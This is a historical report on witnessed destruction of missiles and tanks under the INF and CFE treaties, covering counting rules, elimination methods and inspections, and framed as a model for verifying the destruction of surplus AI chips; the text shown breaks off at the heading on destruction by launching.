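# Witnessed destruction of missiles and tanks under the INF and CFE treaties, and what could carry over to AI chips

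## The two treaties and what they required states to destroy

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) of 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) of 1990 capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe, and obliged their members to remove the surplus, mostly by destroying it. Under both treaties, inspectors from the other side had the right to watch the destruction.

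The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 and Russia left the CFE Treaty in 2023, but the treaties' procedures may still be useful for AI chips. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or tensor processing unit (TPU), built for training and running AI models. Manufacturers make these chips by the million, and developers train the largest models on many thousands of them at once. If governments agreed to limit the computing power available for AI, each would want evidence that its rivals had destroyed their surplus chips rather than hidden them or shipped them elsewhere.

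### The INF Treaty

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a vehicle-mounted missile that could be hidden and moved at short notice. It carried three warheads that could each strike a separate target, while the missiles it replaced carried only one, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. NATO responded in 1979 with a "dual-track" decision. It would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and the United States would negotiate in the meantime.

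The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate, traces it to the Reagan administration's "zero option" of 1981, an offer to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this class. Soviet negotiators at first wanted to keep some. They walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, returned in January 1985 and agreed to give them all up in July 1987.

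Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It required the two states to "eliminate" two classes of missile, which meant destroying them by an agreed procedure. They had 18 months for the shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres) and three years for the intermediate-range ones (1,000 to 5,500 kilometres).

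The United States had to destroy 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, the American missiles were 234 Pershing IIs, 169 older Pershing IAs and 443 cruise missiles. Wolfgang Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, gives the Soviet list as of November 1987: 826 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, 926 shorter-range ones and 84 cruise missiles that had been tested but never deployed. Later updates added ten. The Soviet Union thus gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Richter explains that the two sides had agreed on equal results, which did not require equal numbers at each step.

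The INF Treaty also required both sides to destroy launchers and specified support equipment. Counting these along with the missiles, the Federation of American Scientists gives totals of 5,349 Soviet items and over 2,700 American ones. The treaty did not cover nuclear warheads or missiles launched from ships and aircraft. Each side removed the warheads before destroying the missiles and could reuse them on other weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

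The United States and the Soviet Union were the only parties to the INF Treaty, but both also kept missiles in allied countries. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany therefore agreed separately to admit Soviet inspectors, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed to admit American ones. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its active role in the treaty.

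### The CFE Treaty

The leaders of 16 NATO and six Warsaw Pact states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. They aimed to create a stable balance of forces at lower levels and, above all, to remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. In practice this meant cutting the Soviet lead in numbers, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) calls a fundamental cause of tension in Europe since the Second World War.

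The CFE treaty applied to land from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and covered five categories of weapon, together called treaty-limited equipment (TLE). One category, armoured combat vehicles (ACVs), included armoured personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and a small class of more heavily armed vehicles. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists sets one ceiling for each group of states and a lower one for any single state. The table compares these ceilings with the holdings the two groups declared in November 1990, taken from a Federation of American Scientists history of the treaty.

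| Category | Ceiling for each group | Ceiling for any one state | Warsaw Pact holdings, 1990 | NATO holdings, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| ACVs | 30,000 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

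NATO was already under the ceiling for aircraft and close to it for artillery, and neither group exceeded the ceiling for helicopters. Most of the surplus was Eastern tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery.

Each group divided its ceilings among its members, giving each state its own maximum. A state's reduction liability was the number of items it had to remove from the count to bring its declared holdings down to that maximum. The Soviet Union, for example, declared 20,694 tanks and had a maximum of 13,150, so it had to remove at least 7,544. "Reduction" was broader than the INF Treaty's "elimination" because it included conversion to civilian use and several other permitted methods besides destruction.

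States had to complete a quarter of their reductions within 16 months of the CFE treaty's entry into force, 60 percent within 28 months and all of them within 40. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed the start. States began applying the treaty provisionally on 17 July 1992, which put the final deadline in November 1995. Belarus and Kazakhstan were the last to ratify it, on 30 October 1992. By then eight successor states had replaced the Soviet Union, and the number of parties rose to 30 when Czechoslovakia split in 1993.

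### What a ban and a ceiling ask of inspectors

Article I of the INF Treaty required each side to destroy its missiles and "not have such systems thereafter". From June 1991 neither side could have any, apart from a few disabled missiles on display, so a single working SS-20 would have proved a violation, no matter how many others inspectors had seen destroyed. The treaty also banned production and flight tests, so any newly built missile would have been illegal. A ban does not make hidden weapons easier to find, however, and INF inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list.

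The CFE Treaty limited the number of tanks each state could have between the Atlantic and the Urals. A tank found in a shed was a violation only if it pushed the state's total above that maximum, and no inspector could see the total in one place. States could go on building tanks as long as they removed older ones from the count. Tanks in museums, tanks awaiting export and tanks used only for research did not count.

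Inspectors who watched a state cut up a tank could therefore confirm that it had one fewer. Whether the state had complied depended on how many it had started with and how many it still had, so inspections had to continue after the destruction ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods*, states could inspect 20 percent of each state's "objects of verification" (roughly, its declared units and depots) in the 120 days after the reductions to confirm what remained, and 15 percent every year after that for as long as the treaty lasted.

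### Why destruction, and why witnesses

The negotiators could have agreed to move weapons away from the front or lock them up instead of destroying them. For much of the INF talks, the Soviet side argued that the treaty should cover only missiles in Europe. The United States refused, arguing that an SS-20 moved to Asia could be driven or shipped back. According to Clarke and Socor, the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov insisted on the physical destruction of both missiles and warheads. The treaty required the destruction of the missiles but not the warheads.

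Before the CFE treaty was signed, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, where the destruction requirement did not apply. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, an advocacy paper from the week before the signing, warned that well-maintained weapons could be rushed back in a crisis. The treaty required reductions only of equipment still in the area at signature, which states could not simply move out instead. American officials had told the Senate committee in 1990 to expect the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 pieces of equipment. A year later the committee put the required Soviet reductions at about 23,000.

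Earlier agreements between the superpowers had not used witnesses. *The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, recounts that SALT II, signed in 1979, capped the number of strategic delivery systems. Missile silos and submarine bases are large and don't move, so satellites can count them fairly well. Diplomats call satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means" because each state operates its own and doesn't need permission to enter another's territory.

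On-site inspection depended on politics as much as technology. The United States had proposed it to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, but few agreements before the late 1980s included it. Those that did, for Antarctica and outer space, involved no inspections on American or Soviet territory. The Stockholm Document of 1986 let small teams observe large military exercises, and states carried out five inspections under it in 1987. The INF Treaty gave the two sides the right to more than 340 inspections in its first year.

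Mobile missiles and tanks are much harder to count from orbit than silos because any large garage can hide them. Satellites also cannot show whether a worker has cut through the right part of a gun. Both treaties still used satellites and forbade states to interfere with them. A commentary in Defense One (2020) argues more generally that satellites are essential but not always sufficient, and that each source of information improves the others.

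### The bodies that ran the inspections

On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), and the Defense Department set it up eleven days later. OSIA sent American inspectors to Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors at American ones. The first round of inspections gave them access to 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones within 60 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OSIA's first staff included officers who had served in Pershing and cruise missile units, former military attachés and Russian linguists. The agency later handled American inspections under the CFE Treaty too.

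Its Soviet counterpart was the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. The two governments had agreed in September 1987 to open a centre in each capital for exchanging official messages, such as warnings of missile launches. The American centre, in the State Department, handled only these messages, while the Soviet one also ran the inspections and escorts. The Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* reports that the Soviet centre's director, General Vladimir Medvedev, thought it better to have everything in one organisation.

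Disputes over the INF Treaty went to a Special Verification Commission made up of the two sides. The CFE states met in the Joint Consultative Group (JCG) in Vienna, where they settled technical questions, updated the lists of weapon types and discussed possible evasions. The JCG decided by consensus, which the treaty defined as the absence of any objection, so a single state could block a new procedure.

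### The parts of a missile system and a tank

A ballistic missile has one or more stages, each a rocket that burns out and drops away before the next one takes over. In a solid-fuel missile such as the SS-20 or Pershing II, most of each stage is the motor case, a strong tube packed with propellant, with a nozzle at the rear where the hot gas escapes. The front section, above the last stage, holds the warhead and guidance equipment. Older types such as the SS-4 burned liquid fuel, and the INF Treaty listed their propellant tanks for destruction.

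Some missiles, including the SS-20, spend their service life inside a launch canister, a closed tube that protects the missile in storage and on the road and from which the crew fires it. The launcher holds and fires the missile. For most INF weapons, it was a heavy vehicle that also carried the missile and raised it upright. Ground-launched cruise missiles also used canisters and launchers, but the missile resembles a small pilotless jet, with an airframe, wings and a tail.

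A tank's hull is the armoured body that carries the engine, tracks and driver. The turret, which holds the main gun, sits on top of the hull and rotates. The breech, at the rear of the gun, opens to take a shell and then seals the barrel against the pressure of firing. The trunnions are two thick pins, one on each side of the gun, that rest in mounts in the turret and let the barrel tilt up and down.

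The CFE rules focused on the parts that made a tank a weapon, because a tank with a ruined breech or trunnions may still drive but cannot fire its gun properly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reductions*, the critical components were the gun tube, breech, trunnions and their mounts, hull and turret, while the owner could salvage the radios and sell the rest as scrap.

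## Deciding which weapons counted

Before a state could get credit for destroying a missile or a tank, the parties had to agree on what counted as one. A missile can be separated into stages, and a closed canister looks the same whether it is full or empty. Armies have light tanks, self-propelled guns that resemble tanks, and ambulances with the same hull as a troop carrier. The INF negotiators relied mainly on a list of named types with their measurements. The CFE negotiators combined lists with general definitions, because their treaty let states keep introducing new weapons.

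### The named missiles

The INF Treaty lists each "existing type" of missile by both sides' names, so the SS-20 also appears under its Soviet name, RSD-10. The intermediate-range types are the American Pershing II and BGM-109G cruise missile and the Soviet SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. The shorter-range types are the American Pershing IA and the Soviet SS-12 and SS-23. A separate article covers two missiles that the sides had tested but never deployed, the American Pershing IB and the Soviet SSC-X-4 cruise missile.

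Once a side had tested or deployed any missile of a type as a weapon, all missiles of that type counted. If one launcher had ever held or fired a type of missile, all launchers of the same model counted as launchers for that type. Neither side could exempt part of its stock by calling it experimental or using it for another purpose.

The Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), the treaty's data annex, recorded where these weapons were on 1 November 1987. The text published by the State Department gives the coordinates of each site and the number of items there. The base at Postavy, now in Belarus, had nine SS-20s, nine canisters, nine launchers and nine fixed structures for the launchers. A depot at Kolosovo held 144 SS-20s but no SS-20 launchers. Each side had to update its figures every six months.

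The MOU also gave the dimensions of each type, with photographs. An SS-20 was 16.49 metres long and weighed 42.7 tonnes in its canister. American and Soviet inspectors could check these figures only during the first round of inspections. The host presented at least eight to twelve examples of each item, and the inspectors picked one at random to weigh and measure. The only exception was the Pershing IA launcher, because the United States had just one.

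These measurements also determined where inspectors could search. At a Soviet site, they could examine any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold one of the smallest listed items, such as the 4.38-metre first stage of an SS-12. If the host said a container held a listed missile, inspectors could only measure the container from outside, to confirm that it had no room for a second missile.

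The two governments had to correct the data before the treaty took effect. In notes exchanged on 21 May 1988, they corrected the listed number of American intermediate-range missiles from 689 to 695 and the listed height of the American cruise missile launcher from 2.64 to 3.5 metres. An inspector using the original height would have found a genuine launcher almost a metre too tall.

### Which parts counted

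The treaty's Elimination Protocol specified what each side had to destroy for each type of missile.

| Missile | Items to destroy besides the missile |
|---|---|
| Pershing II | Launcher, launch pad shelter |
| BGM-109G | Launch canister, launcher |
| Pershing IA | Launcher |
| Pershing IB | None |
| SS-20 | Launch canister, launcher, transporter vehicle, fixed structure for a launcher |
| SS-4 | Transporter vehicle, erector, launch stand, propellant tanks |
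| SS-5 | None |
| SSC-X-4 | Launch canister, launcher |
| SS-12 and SS-23 | Launcher, transporter vehicle |

Both sides also had to destroy their training equipment, including full-size dummy missiles. A dummy left in a depot could have passed for a real missile, or a real missile for a dummy. Even the vehicles used to train launcher drivers counted as training launchers. The United States had 29 of these and the Soviet Union 65.

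For missiles stored in pieces, the longest stage counted as a complete missile. For an SS-20, therefore, only the first stage (8.58 metres) counted towards the total, not the second (4.60 metres). The sides listed second stages separately and had to destroy them too, including any spares. For cruise missiles, the airframe counted as the missile.

An SS-20 canister counted as a missile unless its owner proved, to the other side's satisfaction, that it held no SS-20. This put the burden of proof on the side that could open the canister. Before the host destroyed a canister, inspectors could look in from both ends or use a measuring device. If they still doubted what was inside, the host had to resolve their doubts.

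The negotiators used a similar shortcut for warheads. Every SS-20 counted as carrying three, whatever was on it, so nobody had to open the front section to check. After 29 months, each side was limited to a total of 180 warheads on its deployed missiles, which allowed 60 SS-20s or 180 Pershing IIs.

### Missiles outside the list

The INF Treaty banned every ground-launched missile within its range limits, whether or not the treaty listed it by name, so that the ban would cover missiles that did not exist yet. A ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, and a cruise missile's was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Another state can track a ballistic test from outside, but it needs to know about a cruise missile's engine and fuel supply to calculate its full range.

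The INF Treaty's ban applied only to "weapon-delivery vehicles", so unarmed vehicles remained legal. The two governments had to clarify this term before ratification. In an exchange of notes on 12 May 1988, they agreed that a weapon meant any warhead, mechanism or device designed to damage or destroy a target, including those based on future technologies.

The INF Treaty exempted missiles built solely to intercept objects in the air or in space, and rockets used to launch research experiments. The research rockets had to use different stages from the banned missiles, and each side could have up to 35 launchers for them. The launchers had to stand above ground at listed sites, but inspectors had no right to visit those sites.

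### Weight, calibre and purpose

The CFE Treaty's definitions mix measurements with descriptions of what a weapon is for. The table summarises the definitions in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) and lists the three kinds of armoured combat vehicle (ACV) separately.

| Type | Measurements and equipment | Purpose or design |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tank | Tracks, at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn full circle | Heavy firepower and protection; not primarily for carrying troops |
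| ACV: armoured personnel carrier | As a rule, a weapon under 20 mm | Carries a combat infantry squad |
| ACV: armoured infantry fighting vehicle | A cannon of at least 20 mm | Primarily carries a squad, which can normally fire from inside |
| ACV: heavy armament combat vehicle | At least 6 tonnes unladen, a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm | Any such vehicle that fits none of the definitions above |
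| Artillery | Calibre of at least 100 mm | Mainly indirect fire, including mortars and rocket launchers |
| Combat aircraft | No size threshold | Attacks targets; reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions also count |
| Attack helicopter | Guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming and firing them | Combat |

Unladen weight excluded fuel, ammunition, crew, tools and removable reactive armour (blocks that explode outwards to disrupt an incoming shell). A wheeled vehicle also counted as a tank if it entered service after the treaty and met all the other criteria.

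States needed to distinguish the three kinds of armoured combat vehicle (ACV) because the treaty set lower limits on some kinds. Of the 30,000 ACVs allowed to each group, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament vehicles, and no more than 1,500 of those could be heavy armament vehicles. The Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank with a 76 mm gun, was too light to be a battle tank and counted against the limit of 1,500.

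CFE inspectors could check a gun's calibre with the tape measures they were allowed to bring, but weight was harder to check. Their permitted equipment included cameras, binoculars, torches and laptops but no scales, and they needed the host's approval for anything else. In practice, they had to recognise the type of tank and rely on the weight its owner had declared. INF inspectors, by contrast, could bring portable weighing devices.

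Some weapons met a definition but did not count. Besides the exemptions for museums, exports and research, states could leave out weapons still being manufactured and weapons that took no more than seven days to cross the treaty area. They could also leave out decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal, up to one percent of their holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater.

Armoured personnel carriers held by internal security forces did not count towards the limits, but these forces' infantry fighting vehicles counted once a state had more than 1,000 of them. If a state reported an unusually high number of exempt weapons for more than two years running, the other states could ask it to explain in the Joint Consultative Group (JCG).

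### The lists and photographs

The Protocol on Existing Types, an annex to the CFE Treaty, named the weapons that met the definitions in November 1990. Its tank list ran from the T-34, a Soviet design from the Second World War, to the American M-1 and Soviet T-80. All models and versions of a listed tank counted. All versions of armoured personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles also counted, unless they appeared on a separate list of exceptions. A state could exempt a version only if the other states agreed to put it on that list.

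Whether an aircraft counted could depend on one letter in its name. The Alpha Jet A was on the list of combat aircraft, while the Alpha Jet E was on the list of primary trainers, which did not count.

Each state supplied photographs of one example of every type, showing the front, top and one side. The specifications were strict:

- The prints had to be black and white, in sharp focus, and measure 13 by 18 centimetres.
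- The weapon had to fill at least 80 percent of the picture's height or width.
- A measuring pole marked in alternating black and white half-metres had to stand beside or against it.

States did not have to photograph versions that looked much the same from outside. Technical data, such as a tank's gun calibre and unladen weight, went on the side-view photograph.

### Look-alikes

Armies often use the same armoured hull for different jobs, such as carrying an infantry squad, a radio room or a repair crew. Under the CFE treaty, a vehicle was a "look-alike" if it shared a chassis with a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resembled it from outside, but had no gun of 20 mm or more and could not carry a combat infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count towards the ceilings, but states still had to report how many they had and where.

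Because the difference was on the inside, the photographs of look-alikes had to show the interior. Inspectors who found one could have its doors or hatches opened and look in from outside. The host could cover sensitive equipment, but the inspectors had the right to confirm that the vehicle could not transport a squad.

The MT-LB, a lightly armoured tracked vehicle used by the Soviet Union and its allies, shows how the rules worked for a single family.

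| Version | Status | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| MT-LB with seats for an infantry squad | Armoured personnel carrier | Yes, as an ACV |
| MT-LB-AT, modified so that it cannot carry a squad | Look-alike | No, but reported |
| Specialised versions such as the MTP-LB repair vehicle | Look-alike | No, but reported |
| Tundzha, with a 120 mm mortar | Artillery | Yes, as artillery |
| Ambulance | Neither an ACV nor a look-alike | No |

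An army could turn a basic MT-LB into an MT-LB-AT by removing the squad's seats on the left-hand side and welding the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this was one of the authorised ways to make reductions. States did not have to do this work at a reduction site, where inspectors had the right to watch, but they had to finish it by the same final deadline as their other reductions. In June 1991, the Soviet Union promised to modify 753 MT-LBs as part of a settlement over equipment in its naval units.

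The version of the American M113 with a 4.2-inch (107 mm) mortar was on the look-alike list, but its mortar counted as artillery. In the version with an 81 mm mortar, neither the vehicle nor the mortar counted.

### Turning combat aircraft into trainers

Air forces train pilots on two-seat versions of combat aircraft, and many of these trainers can carry weapons. The CFE Treaty let states disarm some of them and remove them from the count without destroying them. Only seven models qualified, all Soviet designs: the Su-15U, Su-17U, MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U and UIL-28. States could not add models to the list later.

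Each state could reclassify up to 550 aircraft, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us. This was a generous allowance, equal to more than a tenth of the 5,150 combat aircraft that any one state could have. The procedure had six steps:

1. By the treaty's entry into force, the state told the others how many aircraft of each model it planned to disarm. It also gave the number that had no weapon systems and needed only certification.
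2. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model, it sent them a diagram of the weapon systems and a list of the parts it would remove. Photographs showed the position of each part before and after removal.
3. Technicians removed the weapon mountings, the controls for selecting and firing weapons, and any aiming equipment that was not part of the navigation system. They also removed reconnaissance and electronic warfare equipment, then took out the wiring or cut sections from it. If a mounting was built into the airframe, they made it unusable.
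4. At least 15 days before certification, the state announced the place, the dates and the serial number of each aircraft. It also named the units that had owned the aircraft and would receive them.
5. Inspectors could spend up to two days at the site. They could enter the cockpit, check the serial number and have access panels removed to see where the parts had been.
6. The state announced the result within seven days. The others then had 30 days to report an ambiguity, meaning a doubt about whether the aircraft met the terms. If any state did so, the aircraft stayed on the count until the parties resolved the matter.

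The host could not refuse a certification inspection, and these visits did not use up a state's quota of other inspections. If nobody inspected or objected, the aircraft was still removed from the count. Inspectors who later found a reclassified trainer at an air base could examine its interior again.

### Moving helicopters between categories

The treaty divided attack helicopters into two groups. Specialised attack helicopters, such as the American Apache and Soviet Mi-24, were designed mainly to use guided weapons. All versions counted except for up to 100 Soviet Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks equipped for reconnaissance, spotting, or sampling for chemical, biological and radiological contamination. Any beyond 100 counted regardless of equipment.

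A state could take a multi-purpose attack helicopter off the count by converting it into a "combat support helicopter". The Soviet Mi-8 was listed as both types, so the status of each aircraft depended on its equipment. To convert one, technicians had to remove the attachments for guided weapons and the whole system for aiming and firing them, including its wiring. The helicopter could keep its guns and unguided rockets, whereas a reclassified trainer aircraft had to lose every weapon system.

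Certification followed much the same steps as for trainers, but the protocol set no limit on the number of helicopters. Each helicopter needed the manufacturer's serial number stamped permanently into a main part of its frame, which made it harder to present the same one twice. Inspectors could also ask to see weapon components switched on, but the host could refuse this request.

### Lists against definitions

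Lists made inspections quick because an inspector with a photograph of a T-72 did not have to decide whether its protection was "high" or its gun "primarily" for fighting tanks. The INF negotiators could use a nearly closed list because their treaty allowed no new models.

The CFE lists went out of date whenever an army introduced a new model. Its government then had to notify the other states and send photographs and technical data, and the JCG had to start updating the lists within 60 days. The updates needed the JCG's consensus, but national parliaments did not have to ratify them because they did not count as treaty amendments.

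A new tank missing from the list still counted, because the ceilings applied to every weapon that met the definitions. But inspectors would have no official photograph to compare it with until its owner reported it.

The definitions were easier to dispute, especially where they used terms such as "as a rule" and "normally". Numerical thresholds were clearer, but designers could build weapons that fell just below them. This would have gained little for a tank, because a 16-tonne tracked vehicle with a 105 mm gun would have avoided the tank limit but still counted as a heavy armament vehicle. Artillery had no lower category, so a 98 mm mortar would not have counted at all.

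A vehicle's purpose was the hardest thing to verify, since an empty vehicle can carry soldiers one day and radios the next. The negotiators therefore tied purpose to physical features such as seats, wiring and welds. Some changes to these features were easy to reverse. A workshop could cut the six welds in an MT-LB-AT and put the seats back, and inspectors would know only if they returned and looked inside.

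## How missiles were burned, blown up, launched, cut and crushed

The INF negotiators wanted the damage to be irreparable. The Elimination Protocol, in full the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), set out what each side had to destroy and how to destroy each type of missile, launcher and support vehicle. Each side destroyed its own equipment and chose the tools. The two governments could also agree on a different method if it achieved the same result.

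The two countries used twelve sites, four American and eight Soviet. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of OSIA by Joseph Harahan, lists which missiles went to which site. The table shows that list alongside the protocol's requirements for the body of each missile.

| Missile | What the owner had to do to the body | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | Burn or blow up the stages, then destroy what remained | Longhorn, Texas; Pueblo, Colorado |
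| Pershing IA | Same as Pershing II | Longhorn |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | Cut the airframe lengthwise; cut off the wings and tail | Davis-Monthan, Arizona |
| SS-20 | Blow up the missile in its canister or burn the stages, then destroy what remained; or launch it | Kapustin Yar; launches from Chita and Kansk |
| SS-12 and SS-23 | Blow up the missile or burn the stages, then destroy what remained | Saryozek |
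| SS-4 and SS-5 | Cut off the nozzles; cut the propellant tanks and instrument compartment in two | Lesnaya |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Same as BGM-109G | Jelgava |

Launchers often went to different sites from their missiles. The United States destroyed Pershing II launchers at Hausen in West Germany as well as at Pueblo, and the Soviet Union sent SS-20 launchers to Sarny in Ukraine. For the shorter-range missiles, Richter explains, the treaty required at least 1,000 kilometres between the site holding the missiles and the site holding their launchers. The Soviet Union therefore kept the SS-12s and SS-23s awaiting destruction in Kazakhstan and their launchers in Belarus, so nobody could quickly reunite them.

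### Where to cut

Many of the cuts had to be made "at locations that are not assembly joints", meaning away from the places where parts are designed to come apart. If workers had unbolted a launcher's lifting arm at its hinge, the army could have bolted it back on. An arm cut through solid metal would have to be welded back together, and the weld would then have to bear the weight of a missile. The State Department's analysis of the treaty, which the White House sent to the Senate, explains that cuts away from the joints made the parts substantially harder to reassemble.

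The protocol also repeatedly specified "two pieces of approximately equal size". This stopped an owner from trimming a few centimetres off one end of a part and calling it destroyed, and an inspector could check compliance by eye. The protocol left some room for judgement, since it gave no tolerance for "approximately" and no maximum thickness for a part the owner chose to flatten.

To destroy a Pershing II launcher, American workers removed the erector-launcher mechanism, which raised and held the missile, and cut each of its components in half away from the joints. They then removed the other launch equipment and cut the chassis in two, a cut the United States had proposed for its own launchers. Soviet crews cut only a short section off the rear of an SS-20 launcher's chassis, which could still work as a vehicle. They also had to cut off the mountings for the erector and the levelling supports,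 the legs that steadied the vehicle during a launch, and then cut the supports in half.

The owner could choose whether to cut, crush, flatten or blow up many other parts, such as launch canisters. The protocol also required the owner to burn, crush, flatten or blow up any nozzle, motor case or solid fuel that survived a fire or explosion.

### Firing a Pershing II on the ground

Solid propellant cannot be drained from a motor, so the United States disposed of it by static firing, in which workers fastened the motor to a stand, ignited it and let it burn out. According to the State Department's analysis, this counted as "burning" under the treaty and was the method the United States had used most often to destroy missiles.

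A Pershing II had two stages, so each missile needed two firings. The full sequence was as follows:

1. Before the missile reached the site, the Army could remove the nuclear device and the guidance parts.
2. A Soviet inspector recorded what the Americans were about to destroy and checked that the stages carried no measuring instruments.
3. Workers secured a stage in the stand and fired it until the fuel ran out.
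4. They crushed the empty motor case and nozzle, and burned any fuel that was left.
5. They crushed or flattened the front section.

At Longhorn, an Army ammunition plant in east Texas, octagonal rings held the motor while it burned, and a concrete block in front kept it from breaking free. Workers then flattened the empty case in a modified car crusher and buried the scrap at the plant.

On 31 May 1988, a Pershing II motor burned for 56 seconds in a trial at Pueblo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket Motor Burned to Test Demolition Site*. A bright white flame reached about 24 metres from the nozzle, followed by a brownish plume that the wind carried across the plains. Bad weather had delayed the test several times, and this was the last possible day because the treaty took effect the next morning. After that, any such firing would have counted as an elimination, which required 30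 days' notice and the presence of Soviet inspectors.

The first American elimination under the treaty took place at Longhorn on 8 September 1988. It involved two stages of the older Pershing IA, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although some accounts describe two complete missiles. Vice President George Bush, almost a hundred journalists and a twelve-man Soviet team watched. *A Breakthrough in Arms Control?* (1988), Frances Farenthold's eyewitness report for the *Texas Observer*, describes a roar that shook the spectators' bodies despite their earplugs. The Soviet inspectors watched from a bunker, then walked behind one of the spent casings as a vehicle towed it to the crusher. Farenthold thought they and their American escorts looked like a funeral procession.

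The ban on instruments prevented either side from using the destruction as a weapons test. Engineers develop rocket motors on the same kind of stand, with sensors that measure thrust, pressure and temperature. Without the ban, data from the required burns might have helped with missiles that the treaty did not cover. The SS-20's first stage, for example, closely resembled that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union was keeping. After checking a stage for instruments, an inspector had to watch it continuously until the burn was over, so nobody could attach any.

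### Blowing up an SS-20

At Kapustin Yar, a missile test range in southern Russia, the Soviet Union blew up SS-20s, although it could have burned them stage by stage too. The protocol let a crew blow up the missile inside its launch canister, so one blast disposed of two listed items.

The Federation of American Scientists dates the first SS-20 elimination at Kapustin Yar to 22 July 1988. NZPA-Reuter's *SS-20 missiles blown up* (1988) reports that a crew blew up three more in late August with 625 kilograms of dynamite. That is about 208 kilograms per missile, or half a percent of the weight of an SS-20 in its canister. The Los Angeles Times' *‘A Changing Relationship’* explains that the dynamite only had to set off the propellant, which did most of the damage.

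Roland Lajoie, OSIA's first director, led the American team in August and described the visit in a status report, *The INF Treaty*. The hosts had opened both ends of the canisters so that the inspectors could take measurements and confirm that the missiles were SS-20s. Lajoie stood inside one canister. The inspectors then withdrew six kilometres.

This early check mattered more for an explosion than for a static firing. Inspectors at Longhorn could follow a recognisable motor case from the stand to the crusher, but the blast at Kapustin Yar left fragments, and inspectors could not have told the number or type of missiles from these alone.

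The explosion did not destroy the front section, which Soviet crews had to crush or flatten separately. On 12 May 1991, before blowing up the last two SS-20s, they crushed both front sections, including the instrument compartments and the re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect the warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere).

The rules for the SS-12 and SS-23 were slightly looser, because a crew could blow up the front section together with the rest of the missile. Bill Thompson's *Saryozek* (1988), a trade unionist's account, describes the destruction of the first four SS-12s on 1 August 1988. Ten American inspectors watched from a hilltop about three kilometres away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Begin Destroying Missiles as Inspectors Watch*. About 20 journalists and 100 peace activists stood on the next hill and walked down to the crater afterwards.

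### Cutting up cruise missiles and liquid-fuelled missiles

The BGM-109G cruise missile had no large stages of solid fuel to burn. At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, technicians cut the airframe lengthwise into two pieces, then cut off the wings and tail at points other than the joints. They also crushed or flattened the front section. A crosswise cut would have left two intact tubes that a repair crew might have joined with a sleeve.

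The launch canister had to be destroyed separately because, unlike an SS-20 canister, it was not blown up with the missile. Workers could crush it, flatten it, blow it up or cut it into two roughly equal pieces. The Soviet SSC-X-4 went through the same procedure at Jelgava in Latvia.

The SS-4 and SS-5 burned liquid fuel, which crews could keep out of the missile until it was needed. At Lesnaya in Belarus, Soviet workers cut off the engine nozzles at points other than the joints. They also cut the propellant tanks in two, as well as the instrument compartment after removing the guidance parts. The protocol also required the SS-4's front section to be flattened or crushed, but had no such requirement for the SS-5, of which only six remained.

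Training missiles contained no propellant, so their owners could crush them, flatten them, cut them in half or blow them up, either at an elimination site or wherever the missiles were kept. Inspectors had no right to watch this work and could only visit afterwards to confirm that it was complete.

### Destruction by launching

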